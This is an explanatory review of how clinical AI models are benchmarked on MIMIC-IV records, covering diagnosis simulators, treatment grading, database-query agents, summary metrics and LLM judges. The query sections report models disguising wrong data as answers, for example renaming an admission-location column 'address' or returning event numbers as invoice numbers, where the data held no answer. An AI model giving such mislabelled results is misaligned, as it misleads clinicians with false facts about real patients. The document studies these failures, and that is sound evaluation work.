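When an agent orders a test that the patient never had, the benchmark can reply that no result is available. This is true, but it can reveal what the doctors suspected. If an agent orders lipase, a blood test for pancreatitis, and gets this reply, it can infer that the doctors probably didn't suspect pancreatitis. The reply also penalises an agent that takes a different but sensible route, because the agent uses up a step and learns nothing about the patient's condition. Reporting every missing test as normal would be worse, because some of those tests would have been abnormal.

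Another way is to evaluate one decision at a time. The agent sees the real record up to some point and recommends the next test. The following question starts again from the real record, whatever the agent recommended. All the evidence is real, but a bad choice doesn't affect what the agent sees next. This method therefore can't show whether the agent would recover from a bad choice or stop too early.

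The remaining option is to make up a plausible result. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment*, did this with DiagGym, a simulator they trained on MIMIC-IV to predict real patients' test results. It takes the patient's history, the final diagnosis, all earlier results and the name of the next test, and writes a result as text.

Three physicians reviewed 100 cases simulated by DiagGym, and at least two of them judged the results consistent in 95% of the cases, compared with 54% for DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general model doing the same job. But a consistent result isn't necessarily the one the patient would have had. If the invented man with the bile duct infection had never had a chest scan, DiagGym would generate a report that fitted his infection, whereas a real scan might have shown an early lung tumour.

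Because the simulator starts from the recorded diagnosis, it will tend to produce evidence that supports that diagnosis. If the doctors were wrong, an agent that ordered a better test would probably receive a result that supported their diagnosis, so this kind of simulator can't show that the agent would have caught their mistake. The HINDAUDIT tests found little sign that simulators make the diagnosis too easy to guess, but that is a different problem.

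### Training agents in DiagGym

Qiu and colleagues also used the simulator to train agents, which they call DiagAgent. For each practice patient, the agent orders tests, receives simulated results and names a diagnosis. Unlike the simulator, it isn't told the answer. It then receives a reward with three parts:

> reward = λ₁ × correct diagnosis + λ₂ × relevant tests + λ₃ × few steps

The λs set the weight of each part. An agent can practise this way on thousands of patients without risk to a real patient.

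The table shows how the version with 14 billion parameters did on 750 MIMIC-IV patients.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Next test matches one in the rest of the real record | 68.5% |
| Correct diagnosis from the real results | 87.9% |
| Correct diagnosis after choosing its own tests in the simulator | 62.6% |
| Share of the recorded tests that it ordered in the simulator | 52.1% |

The diagnosis score is about 25 points lower when the agent has to choose its own tests, a bigger drop than in MIMIC-CDM. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since one uses real results and the other simulated ones. Still, the agent was about 11 points more accurate than the next-best model in the simulator. It took 6.7 steps on average, compared with about 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3, so part of its advantage comes from having learned to investigate for longer.

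DiagAgent trained on patients from the same hospital and in DiagGym, the same simulator that produced the test results. It may have learned how DiagGym tends to generate results as well as how to investigate an illness. On cases from three other sources, it was correct 63.8% of the time, compared with 60.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. This smaller lead suggests that much of its advantage on MIMIC-IV was specific to the hospital's data. The test results for these outside cases also came from DiagGym, so the comparison can't show whether the agent would do well with real ones.

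The reward for relevant tests also favours agents that copy the hospital's routine, including its unnecessary tests. The researchers compared the tests that the models chose with those that the doctors had ordered. Hospital doctors order many tests out of habit, so an agent that reached the same diagnosis with half as many would have a lower recall.

### Recorded treatment as the right answer

The same problem is more serious for treatment. A patient usually has a definite illness, even if the diagnosis is wrong, but there is often no single right treatment, and the record contains only one team's choice.

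Suppose the man with the bile duct infection received piperacillin-tazobactam, and a model recommends cefepime with metronidazole. Both regimens are accepted treatments for a severe infection of this kind. CLIBENCH compares drugs at four levels of an international classification, and the table shows how it would compare piperacillin-tazobactam with cefepime.

| Level | Recorded drug | Model's drug | Match? | GPT-4o's F1 on all drugs |
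|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drugs against infections | Drugs against infections | Yes | 77.1 |
| 2 | Antibacterials | Antibacterials | Yes | 74.5 |
| 3 | Penicillins | Other beta-lactams | No | 55.2 |
| 4 | Penicillin combinations | Fourth-generation cephalosporins | No | 47.4 |

GPT-4o's score falls most between levels 2 and 3, where reasonable alternatives start to count as errors. Some of the answers counted as errors are really wrong, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the reasonable alternatives. Using the broader levels doesn't solve this, because at level 2 an ineffective antibiotic matches just as well as a suitable one.

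CLIBENCH uses the first drugs ordered after admission as the correct answers, but this man received his first antibiotic in the emergency department more than two hours earlier. Unless the ward team reordered it straight away, the correct answers would omit the most urgent treatment of his stay, and a model that recommended it would lose precision.

Matching the record is a fair test of whether a model can predict what the doctors did. EHRBench tests this, since the model must pick the treatment "most likely to be prescribed". If a hospital gives too many patients antibiotics, a model that predicts this will score well. Judging what the patient should have received requires another standard. The outcome doesn't provide one, because although this man recovered, he might also have recovered on the other antibiotic.

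Hager and colleagues checked the models' treatment recommendations against both clinical guidelines and the patient record. For each treatment that the guidelines recommend, they tested a model only on patients who had received it and whom the model had diagnosed correctly. Of 957 patients with appendicitis, 808 had their appendix removed. Llama 2 Chat correctly diagnosed 603 of those 808 and recommended the operation for 97.5% of the 603. This standard is better than the record alone because both the guidelines and the patient's doctors supported the treatment. The models did much worse on treatments for severe cases, such as removing part of the bowel when it had burst.

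However, the test only detects treatments that a model leaves out. A model that recommended surgery for everyone would score 100% on surgery, because the test counts only patients who had the operation. The test also can't show that a model was right to recommend a treatment the doctors had wrongly omitted.

Clinicians can also set the grading standard. For some patients in DiagGym's benchmark, physicians wrote weighted criteria, such as which examinations must come first and which illnesses the agent must rule out. DiagAgent met only 32.9% of these criteria by weight on the MIMIC-IV cases, although it named the right diagnosis for 62.6% of patients in the larger set. The gap was similar in *KlinikeBench* (2026), which used 333 simulated patients written by clinicians. The highest diagnostic accuracy among 31 models was 90.7%, but no model passed more than 29.4% of cases when it also had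 to ask every essential question and take every required action.

Clinicians could do the same for treatment in MIMIC-IV. For each patient, a panel would see only the record up to the cut-off time and list acceptable and dangerous treatments separately. Cefepime would then count as correct for this man, and a drug with a recorded allergy in his chart would score lower than no answer. Panel members would sometimes disagree, which would help identify cases that have no single right answer.

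## Testing record questions, database queries and agents

A nurse may want a patient's last blood pressure, and a researcher may want to know how many patients had dialysis. Getting these answers from the hospital's tables usually takes a query in SQL, the standard database language, which few clinicians can write. Some benchmarks therefore test whether a language model can write the query. Newer ones also test whether it can find the right records, ask for clarification when a request is unclear, and decline when the data contain no answer.

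### From a question to a query

Suppose a doctor asks how a patient's systolic blood pressure changed between the last two measurements. The model has to work out that MIMIC-IV keeps these readings in a table called "chartevents" and the names of the measurements in another called "d_items". The query selects the patient and the measurement, sorts the readings with the newest first and keeps two:

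```
SELECT c.valuenum
FROM chartevents c JOIN d_items d ON c.itemid = d.itemid
WHERE c.subject_id = 10012
  AND d.label = 'Non Invasive Blood Pressure systolic'
ORDER BY c.charttime DESC
LIMIT 2;
```

If the readings in order of time are 111, 119 and 110 mmHg, the query returns 110 and 119, and the change is −9.

A query with the wrong time logic can run without an error message. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar question on which Claude Sonnet 4 compared the first reading with the second-to-last and reported +8 mmHg, when the right answer was −9. With the invented readings above, the same mistake gives 119 − 111 = +8, and the doctor would think the patient's blood pressure was rising.

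A model can also return an answer when the database doesn't contain the information requested. *SCARE* (Lee, Chay and Choi, 2025) gives the example of a request for a patient's address, which MIMIC-IV doesn't contain. A model wrote a query that selected the column "admission_location" and renamed it "address". That column records where the patient was admitted from, such as the emergency room. The query is valid SQL, and the result looks like an answer.

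Declining is not always the right response to a difficult question, however.

| Kind of question | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | How many people were admitted to the hospital? | Count each person once |
| Answerable, but with nothing to find | Which antibiotics did this patient receive? (There were none.) | Report that the record shows none |
| Ambiguous | How many current patients meet the high-risk criteria? | Ask which criteria |
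| Unanswerable | Did this patient's family visit during the first intensive-care stay? | Explain that the database doesn't record visits |

*FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) reports that about 24% of the questions it adapted from EHRSQL, an older set of record questions, correctly returned nothing on the original MIMIC-IV tables. A model that assumes every empty result means a bad query would get many of these questions wrong.

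Most benchmarks check a query by comparing its result with the expected one, which can hide mistakes. In SCARE's version of the first question in the table, a model counted rows in the admissions table, so it counted anyone admitted twice as two people. That query would give the right number in a small test database where nobody had been admitted more than once.

### EHRSQL 2024 and M3

EHRSQL began with a poll of more than 200 staff at a South Korean university hospital about what they would ask a voice assistant that could search patient records. For the 2024 version, Lee, Kweon and colleagues used ChatGPT to reword the resulting question templates and linked them to the 100 patients in MIMIC-IV's public demo (*Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling*, 2024). The test set has 934 answerable questions and 233 unanswerable ones.

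M3 connects a language model to MIMIC-IV so that the model can look through the tables, write a query and run it. Al Attrach and colleagues tested it on random samples from EHRSQL 2024. On 100 answerable questions, Claude Sonnet 4 got 94 right, and gpt-oss-20B, an open OpenAI model that the researchers ran on a laptop, got 93. This difference is too small to show that either model is better.

At least one of the models failed on ten questions, and the researchers attribute five of these failures to unclear wording. One question asked how many days had passed since a patient's last stay in the discharge lounge. Both models counted from the end of the stay, but the answer key was based on its start. Either reading is reasonable, and the best response would have been to ask which was meant, but nobody was available to answer. Another question asked for the number of "current patients" aged 60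 or above. Claude counted 44 people with no recorded death, but only one was still in the hospital. This mistake is harder to excuse, since few hospital staff would call someone who went home a current patient.

The answer key has problems too. In the paper's main example, the question is which drugs doctors prescribed most often after a diagnosis of anaemia during the same stay. The query marked correct compares the time of each prescription with the time of the diagnosis. MIMIC-IV's own diagnosis table has no times, so the benchmark's version must have an added time column. On the original database, a model would be right to decline this question.

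### Abstaining when there is no answer

gpt-oss-20B correctly abstained on 69 of 100 unanswerable questions. In 12 cases it ran a query and gave the result a misleading name. For example, when asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients, it returned internal event numbers. In 15 cases it answered from general knowledge, such as by listing the side effects of the sedative propofol. In the other four, it asked for clarification or misread the question.

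The 12 mislabelled results are probably the most dangerous, because they come from real data and look like facts about real patients. Someone who asks about propofol may be satisfied with a general answer, even though the benchmark counts it as a failure. Al Attrach and colleagues did not test Claude on these questions, so its 94% doesn't show how well it abstains.

The EHRSQL 2024 competition used a score that penalises wrong answers. In its main version, the penalty is ten points.

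| | Model answers | Model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | +1 if right, −10 if wrong | 0 |
| Unanswerable question | −10 | +1 |

A system that abstains on everything scores 20%, because a fifth of the questions are unanswerable. Applied to the M3 results for gpt-oss-20B, with the test set's mix of questions, the score would be

> 0.8 × (0.93 − 10 × 0.07) + 0.2 × (0.69 − 10 × 0.31) = −0.30

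or −30%. If only the 12 mislabelled results count as wrong answers and the rest as abstentions, it rises to 12%, which is still worse than never answering. The best team in 2024 scored 81% with a ChatGPT model fine-tuned for the task, so a model can learn to abstain much better than this, at least on questions like those in its training data.

Whether a penalty of ten is reasonable depends on the use. A researcher who checks every query may lose only a few minutes to a wrong one, but a nurse who is wrongly told that a patient has no recorded penicillin allergy could harm that patient.

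### Asking for details

In EHRSQL 2024, the model gets one complete question. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2025) introduces EHR-ChatQA, a benchmark in which a language model plays a user who starts with a vague request and gives details when asked. The simulated user may also use a name that isn't in the database, such as the brand name Lopressor for metoprolol tartrate, and the agent has to find the matching name.

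The researchers renamed every table and column because leading models had often memorised the MIMIC-IV names. M3 kept names close to the originals, so models may score higher on it than they would on an unfamiliar hospital database.

Each agent attempted every task five times. When the user added conditions one by one, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded at least once on 96.5% of tasks but all five times on only 57.7%. When the user's next request depended on what the agent had found, the figures were 66.2% and 7.5%. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may be more consistent. A benchmark that runs each task only once can't show whether a clinician who repeats a question would get the same answer.

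### Negation and family history in ClinicalBench

Questions about notes raise other problems. A discharge summary might mention that a patient has no chest pain, that her sister had a heart attack at 45 and that a statin would be an option if her cholesterol stays high. A search for "heart attack" would find this note, even though the patient has never had one.

*ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) tests such cases with 400 questions about 43 MIMIC-IV patients. Its nine categories include negation, uncertainty, family history, the order of events and changes between admissions. Eleven of the patients had only one admission, so questions that span admissions can cover only the other 32.

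The table shows how Claude Opus 4.6 scored when given different information. Stinard's system stores facts from the record as a network and gives each a label, such as present, absent, possible or belonging to a relative. It then selects facts according to the type of question.

| Information given to the model | Scored correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the record | 21.8% |
| Passages found by a word search | 52.0% |
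| Network of facts, without labels | 50.0% |
| Network of facts, with labels | 46.2% |
| Labelled facts selected by type of question | 60.2% |
| All the patient's notes | 59.2% |

The labels alone helped with negation but made answers about the order of events much worse. Selecting facts by question type more than offset this loss, but the full system scored only one point higher than giving the model all the notes.

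Even the larger differences are uncertain, because a program scored the answers by looking for keywords. It agreed with a physician's judgement only 54.2% of the time (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). It was usually too strict, but in several categories it ignored whether a statement was affirmed or denied. It could therefore pass both an answer saying the patient had a heart attack and one saying only her sister did.

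The answer key is also unreliable, as an audit of 120 questions found that 56% of the reference answers were defective. The software that wrote the first version had often taken "history of" heart failure to mean that the illness was over, whereas doctors use the phrase for a chronic condition. Eight reference answers attributed a relative's disease to the patient, which is the mistake the benchmark is meant to catch.

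Two outside physicians rated a sample of 100 answers. They agreed that 24% of the answers written without the record were correct, compared with 46% of those from Stinard's system. This is decent evidence that the system is better than answering without the record, but that baseline is easy to beat. Stinard also designed the benchmark, did the audit and founded a company that is exploring uses for the system. The nine categories are a useful list of ways to misread a chart, but the scores are too unreliable to rank methods that are a few points apart.

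### Assisting a physician in PhysAssistBench

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents PhysAssistBench, a benchmark that combines record searches with patient interviews. Its 324 sessions are based on MIMIC-IV patients, and each session has four requests from a physician. The model can use tools to search the record, question the patient and write orders.

In one session, the physician asks for the latest HIV viral load and then types only "Creatinine?" The physician next asks whether metformin, a diabetes drug, is still appropriate. The record shows an active prescription, but the patient, if asked, says they stopped taking it weeks ago because of nausea. A model that only searches the record will discuss kidney function and miss this. Finally, the physician asks for an order to reduce "it" to 250 mg, and the model has to interpret "it" as metformin.

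A language model marks each response against a checklist. The table shows average English scores, in percent, for three of the 14 models.

| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic workup | 67.7 | 67.6 | 61.8 |
| Medication safety | 71.1 | 74.6 | 68.1 |
| Treatment response | 73.4 | 73.7 | 66.6 |
| Discharge planning | 60.8 | 61.6 | 59.9 |

All three did worst at discharge planning, which draws on the widest range of records.

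Claude Opus 4.7 met at least 60% of the checklist on 67.7% of requests, but did so on all four requests in only 23.5% of sessions, the highest share of any model. Du and colleagues interpret this gap as a sign that keeping up quality through a session is a separate ability. However, four independent requests with a 67.7% chance each would all succeed about 21% of the time, which explains most of the gap. The low figure still matters to a physician who needs all four answers.

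Average scores rose by only 2 to 5 points, depending on the type of wording, when the researchers spelled out implicit requests in full. The models scored 26.4 points lower on requests that required a patient interview than on those that needed only the record. Du and colleagues attribute this gap to difficulty in communicating with patients. But many of the record-only requests are simple lookups, on which the models averaged 82.6%, compared with 47.5% on requests that combine several pieces of information. A fair comparison would match the two groups by type of task.

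The interviews also involve little conversation. The model picks a tool, such as one for asking whether the patient takes a named drug, and receives a reply the researchers stored in advance. This tests whether the model requests relevant information and uses it, but not whether it can interview a confused or frightened person.

How much a model searches the record can depend on the language of the request. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 22.5% of sessions in Chinese but only 11.1% in English. Of the requests it passed only in Chinese, 23% failed in English with too few tool calls.

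### Whole analyses in ClinLens

A research question often needs a full analysis rather than a single query. *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on such analyses with 126 tasks built from 20 templates. The data include tables, notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds. In one template, the agent must compare two models that predict deterioration from evidence in the first 24 hours of an admission, one using only the tables and the other using several types of data. The agent writes and runs the code, then submits an answer with files showing which patients, stays and times it used.

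The best system was GPT-5.6 Sol working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. It completed 86.4% of the tasks and got the right final answer on 54.0%, but only 29.4% had both a right answer and a valid analysis.

To find out where analyses go wrong, the researchers examined 1,010 runs by two other models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on tasks that did not involve prediction. The agent identified the right patients in 899 runs, but it also linked the data to the right episode, such as a hospital admission or an examination, in only 59 of them. Some agents linked one X-ray to several admissions.

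This step is tricky because some examinations have no admission number, so the agent has to match them to admissions by time. Suppose the invented man with the bile duct infection had a chest X-ray in the emergency department at 16:00 and was admitted at 17:30. A program that accepts only X-rays taken between admission and discharge would leave this one out. Whether the X-ray should be included depends on the question.

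A wrong analysis can still produce the right answer. The same two models gave 194 right answers across all the tasks, and 111 of them came from analyses that failed at least one check. In one template, agents chose the right label 55 times without once selecting the right set of events. A benchmark that scores only the final answer would count all of these as correct.

The strict score may, however, be too harsh. On 16 of the 20 templates, these two models got no right answers under any of the five agent designs. The tasks may be that hard, or the answer key may depend on conventions that a competent analyst could reasonably set differently. A test with human data scientists would help to settle this, but Zhu and colleagues did not run one, which they list as a limitation. They also note that they favoured tasks that earlier systems had found difficult, ran most tasks once, used data from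 a single health system and have not had a blinded panel of clinicians review the tasks. The 29.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent would succeed at ordinary clinical research.

### What remains synthetic

Most of the work that these benchmarks measure is absent from tests that give the model the evidence and accept only one answer. The table shows which parts of that work each benchmark covers.

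| Test | Finds information in | Chooses tools | Asks | Abstains | Artificial parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 on EHRSQL 2024 | Tables | Yes | No | Yes | Wording of the questions |
| EHR-ChatQA | Tables | Yes | Yes | No | The user |
| ClinicalBench | Notes | No | No | No | First version of the reference answers |
| PhysAssistBench | Tables and notes | Yes | Partly | No | Requests, patient's replies, reference answers |
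| ClinLens | Tables, notes, tracings, images | Yes | No | No | Tasks built from templates |

PhysAssistBench is the broadest test of clinical assistance here and the most synthetic. MIMIC-IV has no conversations, so a language model wrote both the physician's requests and the patient's replies. The replies draw on the admission record and an assigned personality, which includes how reliably the patient takes medicines, so the real patient might have answered differently.

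A physician and trained annotators rated the sessions 4.37 out of 5 for realism, but some oddities remain. In the metformin session, the checklist treats the creatinine as normal, but the final request gives an estimated kidney function of 35, well below normal.

The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model reports missing information. The language model that wrote the requests had a list of the data available for each patient, and a filter rejected any request for which a key search came back empty. Real physicians don't know in advance what the record contains, so they often ask for information it lacks.

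Hospitals' own query logs would be a better source of requests, because they include what staff typed when they were in a hurry or mistaken about the data. EHR-ChatQA used some logs from a partner hospital, but a language model still played the user. Tests with real users would go further. M3 can display its SQL next to each answer so that people can check the query. Al Attrach and colleagues have not yet studied clinical researchers using M3 in their own work, so nobody knows how often they would notice a wrong query.

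## Testing summaries and scoring free text

Summarisation tasks vary widely in difficulty. In the easiest, a model shortens a finished note that contains everything it needs. Writing the hospital-course section is harder, because the model has to explain briefly what happened during a stay and why. The hardest task is drafting a whole discharge summary from earlier records, such as daily notes, test results and drug orders.

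MIMIC-IV has no daily progress notes, so most benchmark makers remove the hospital-course section from a discharge summary and ask a model to write it from the remaining text. "Discharge Me!", the competition behind the DischargeMe benchmark, did this with 109,168 admissions (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of the First Shared Task on Clinical Text Generation*). It also asked models to write the instructions that patients take home.

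This is easier than real drafting because a doctor has already chosen which history and results to include. One team, in *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024* (2024), used the doctor's hospital course as input for the patient instructions, so much of that task was rewriting a finished account in plainer words. Xu and colleagues also warn that later sections of the summary may contain information the doctor would not yet have had.

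Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, used a task closer to real drafting. They compiled laboratory results, imaging, procedures and prescriptions for 4,538 heart bypass admissions in MIMIC-IV, about 3,900 words per case, and had models write the hospital course from these. The input also included diagnoses. If these were the ICD codes, which are assigned after discharge, the models still had some information that would not be available to a clinician drafting the summary.

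### The doctor's text as the answer key

All these benchmarks compare the model's text with what the doctor wrote. But a doctor's summary is only one of many acceptable ones, and it contains information that isn't in the model's input.

*Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (Dua, Wolff and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a doctor's discharge summary is supported by earlier notes. It used 200 admissions from MIMIC-III, which, unlike MIMIC-IV, has daily notes. A language model split each summary into single facts and checked whether the earlier notes supported them. Only 18.8% of the 33,522 facts had support. The rest may include decisions made on the day of discharge, follow-up plans and the doctor's own conclusions. The figure is probably too low for the record as a whole, because the researchers didn't search the tables of drugs and laboratory results. But a model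 that perfectly summarised the notes alone would still have missed about four-fifths of the facts in the doctors' summaries.

The doctor's summary can also leave out information that is in the notes. Llama 3.3, one of the models tested, wrote 6,814 facts that the notes supported, and 3,574 of them were not in the doctor's summary. Some were surely trivial, but others may have been useful, and a comparison with the doctor's text counts them all against the model. As in phenotyping, a model scores higher if it repeats the doctor's omissions than if it corrects them.

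Doctors also make mistakes. Gao and colleagues asked 15 heart surgeons to rate ten model-written hospital courses, with the original doctor's version alongside. The surgeons gave the lowest rating for correctness in 17 of the 150 ratings, and 14 of those were in cases where the model seemed to have miscounted the days since the operation. When the researchers checked the records, they found no such errors in the model's versions but found them in four of the ten doctors' versions. The surgeons had probably trusted the doctor's count, and an automatic metric that used the doctor's version as its reference would have made the same mistake every time.

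### How a wrong dose can score higher

The oldest metrics count shared words. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts. BLEU counts shared runs of up to four words and penalises texts that are too short. METEOR also matches synonyms and words that differ only in their endings. BERTScore and COMET use language models to compare meanings.

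Suppose the invented man with the bile duct infection has a doctor who wrote, "Discharged on ciprofloxacin 500 mg twice daily for seven days," and two models write their own versions.

| Model's sentence | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Discharged on ciprofloxacin 50 mg twice daily for seven days." | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| "He went home with a week of ciprofloxacin, 500 mg every 12 hours." | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0 |

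The first sentence gives a tenth of the right dose but shares nine of its ten words with the doctor's. The second is correct but shares only "ciprofloxacin", "500" and "mg". With a precision of 3/13 and a recall of 3/10, its ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.26. BERTScore should narrow the gap between the two sentences' scores, since "twice daily" and "every 12 hours" mean the same, but it doesn't specially penalize a wrong number.

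BLEU, ROUGE-L and BERTScore are poor guides to what doctors think of individual summaries. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* cites a study in which their correlations with doctors' ratings of correctness were 0.125, 0.16 and 0.18, respectively. Dua and colleagues found that, for Llama 3.3, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on facts that the notes did not support, but only 0.10 with agreement on facts that they did. A higher ROUGE-L therefore mostly indicated that the model had matched the doctor on content it could not have found in the notes, perhaps because such content is often standard wording.

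Averages over many texts can be more reliable. In "Discharge Me!", the average of eight metrics ranked the six best teams in the same order as a panel of clinicians did. But the overall ranking did not show a large difference between the two sections, as the clinicians placed the CSIRO team first for patient instructions and last for the hospital course.

### The benchmark of 16 models

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* (Naemi and Sahafi, 2025) tested models on the easiest task, shortening a finished note, using 30,000 notes that averaged 1,602 words. Each model wrote two summaries of each note. The "extractive" summary had to stay close to the original wording and copy lists, such as medications, word for word. The "abstractive" summary had to describe the case in a new 200-word paragraph, followed by short lists. The table shows the best model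 on each metric, with BLEU on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Metric | Extractive | Abstractive |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Gemma-3-27B, 0.736 | Llama-3-8B, 0.435 |
| ROUGE-2 | DeepSeek-R1-70B, 0.529 | Mixtral-8x22B, 0.351 |
| ROUGE-L | Gemma-3-27B, 0.592 | GPT-4-Turbo, 0.368 |
| BLEU | o3-mini, 39.7 | DeepSeek-R1-70B, 9.4 |
| METEOR | DeepSeek-R1-671B, 0.598 | GPT-4-Turbo, 0.313 |
| COMET | GPT-4-Turbo, 0.755 | Qwen-3-32B, 0.718 |
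| BERTScore F1 | GPT-4o, 0.841 | DeepSeek-R1-70B, 0.837 |

Naemi and Sahafi conclude that Gemma-3-27B was the best extractive model overall and that several models led on abstractive summaries, depending on the metric. The metrics rank the models so differently that the choice of metric largely decides which model comes first. On extractive summaries, o3-mini had the highest BLEU and the lowest BERTScore F1 of all 16 models. The BERTScore results are also within 0.04 of one another on each task, and some are inconsistent. Qwen-3-32B should rank ahead of GPT-4o on extractive summaries, based on the published precision and recall.

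More seriously, nobody systematically checked whether the summaries were right. Clinicians helped refine the prompts but did not rate the results, and the researchers did not count invented facts, wrong doses or missing diagnoses. They also don't say who or what wrote the reference summaries, and MIMIC-IV doesn't come with short versions of its discharge summaries. If the reference was the note itself, a model could raise its score by copying more of it. The benchmark is therefore decent evidence of which models follow the original wording closely, but it gives doctors little basis for choosing one.

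### Scoring by clinicians and by language models

Clinicians can judge a summary against the patient's record, without a reference summary. They usually follow a scoring guide so that their ratings are comparable. One such guide, PDSQI-9, has nine items, including whether the summary is accurate, thorough, succinct and well organised, and whether it uses stigmatising language. Clinicians needed about ten minutes per summary, so rating every summary in the 16-model benchmark once would take about 160,000 hours.

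Researchers therefore often give a language model the same guide and use it as the judge. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* by Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), o3-mini took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary. Its agreement with seven clinicians was 0.818, where 1 is perfect. On a second task, listing a patient's problems from MIMIC-III notes, agreement was 0.710. The judge did better alone than in a discussion with copies of itself, where the models tended to settle on high scores too quickly.

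Model judges seem to do best when the question is narrow. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, ten models voted on whether a summary contained particular key facts. Their agreement with the majority vote of seven physicians was 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. Simpler programs can do much worse, as ClinicalBench's keyword scorer did.

### The November 2026 audit of judges

High average agreement can hide errors that matter. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in six open models with 24 to 235 billion parameters. They gave each model German texts from one university hospital that specialists had already rated. They tried several kinds of prompt, such as the plain scoring guide, detailed rules or worked examples, and also tested a vote among three of the judges.

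| Judge's task | Texts | Agreement among experts | Judges' agreement with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate one text | Summaries of medical reports | 0.96 | 0.62–0.87 |
| Rate one text | Nursing summaries | 0.80 | 0.69–0.86 |
| Find errors | Letters to cancer patients | 0.89 | 0.52–0.88 |
| Choose the better of two texts | Discharge summaries | 0.78 | 0.20–0.50 |

In these figures, 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Pakull and colleagues then replaced the experts with a judge that had done well on each task. The judge gave a different rating from the experts in 57.2% of cases, picked a different winner in 41.7% of comparisons, and missed 10% of the serious errors.

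Agreement on ratings can be high despite the 57.2% because the measure of agreement is lenient. It weights each disagreement by its square, so on a five-point scale a judge that is one point off still gets 1 − (1/4)², or 94%, of the credit. A judge can therefore rate nearly every text a point too high and still agree "almost perfectly" with the experts. The judge came close to this on the report summaries, which it rated on average 1.31 points too high for succinctness and 0.66 points too high for accuracy.

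The bias towards text written by language models is more worrying for benchmarks. The experts preferred the human-written discharge summary in 84.6% of comparisons, but the judge did so in only 66.3%. All six judges leaned towards the model's text, and they changed their answer in 17% to 34% of cases when the researchers swapped the summaries' order. Part of the gap may be due to the experts, who agreed closely on which text seemed human-written and may have favoured a familiar style. With only 35 pairs of summaries, the 41.7% could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 58%.

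Detailed rules made the judges' ratings less accurate, and voting was no better than using a good single judge. The study did not include commercial models, which may do better, but its results are a good reason to be careful with MedHELM's writing scores, which also come from language models. A judge that overrates every model equally can still rank them correctly, but its scores don't show whether any of them writes well enough for a hospital.

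### The New York University study

Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, tested a summarising tool inside a working record system. They took 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. Each patient had two hospital course summaries, one written by the doctors and one drafted by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the notes in the record.

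Ten junior doctors edited both versions without being told which was which. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to improve each text, aiming for a hospital course that was complete, concise, cohesive and free of invented or wrong statements. They changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the doctors'. This suggests the model's drafts were closer to the standard, but the researchers had written the prompt to fit that standard, which gave the model an advantage. The model's drafts were also longer, so the same number of changes made up a smaller share of the text. The difference in characters changed, 617 against 782, was not statistically significant.

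Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions, again without being told who had written them. They found the model's versions more complete and about equally concise and cohesive. But they judged that the doctors' version contained fewer false statements in 26% of the comparisons, and the model's in only 9.5%. Most of these differences were slight. The junior doctors had evidently left some of the model's errors in place, so mistakes may be easy to miss in a draft that needs little editing. The three-minute limit probably made this worse. Newer models can read a whole record at once, which should prevent some of the errors in the order of events.

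| What matters to the reader | How the New York doctors judged it | What word-overlap metrics on MIMIC-IV capture |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing important is missing | Against the patient's record | Whether the text contains the original doctor's words |
| No unnecessary detail | By reading it | Mostly whether its length is similar |
| The story is easy to follow | By reading it | Whether words come in the same order |
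| No false statements | Against the patient's record | Very little, since one wrong number changes one word |
| Little work to correct | By editing it | Nothing |

The biggest difference is that a MIMIC-IV benchmark uses the doctor's original text as the answer key, whereas the New York study evaluated that text alongside the model's. The junior doctors in New York changed almost half of the original text, but in the benchmark it would score 100% by definition. A model that made the same improvements as the junior doctors would therefore lose points for them.

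## Choosing which models to test

Anyone with MIMIC access can test an open model on their own computers. The strongest models run only on company servers, so testing one means sending patients' records to another organisation. The agreement that MIMIC users sign restricts this, so it affects which models researchers test.

### PhysioNet's rules for online models

PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) gives the current rules. The data use agreement forbids sharing access to the data with third parties, which includes using the data on online platforms or sending it through an API (a connection that lets a program use a model on a company's servers). Yet the same page sets conditions for using a cloud service. Researchers must verify that the service doesn't keep the data, train models on it or allow human review of it, and they shouldn't use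 the service if they can't verify this. PhysioNet strongly recommends local models and warns that even a service advertising "zero data retention" may log or cache records internally.

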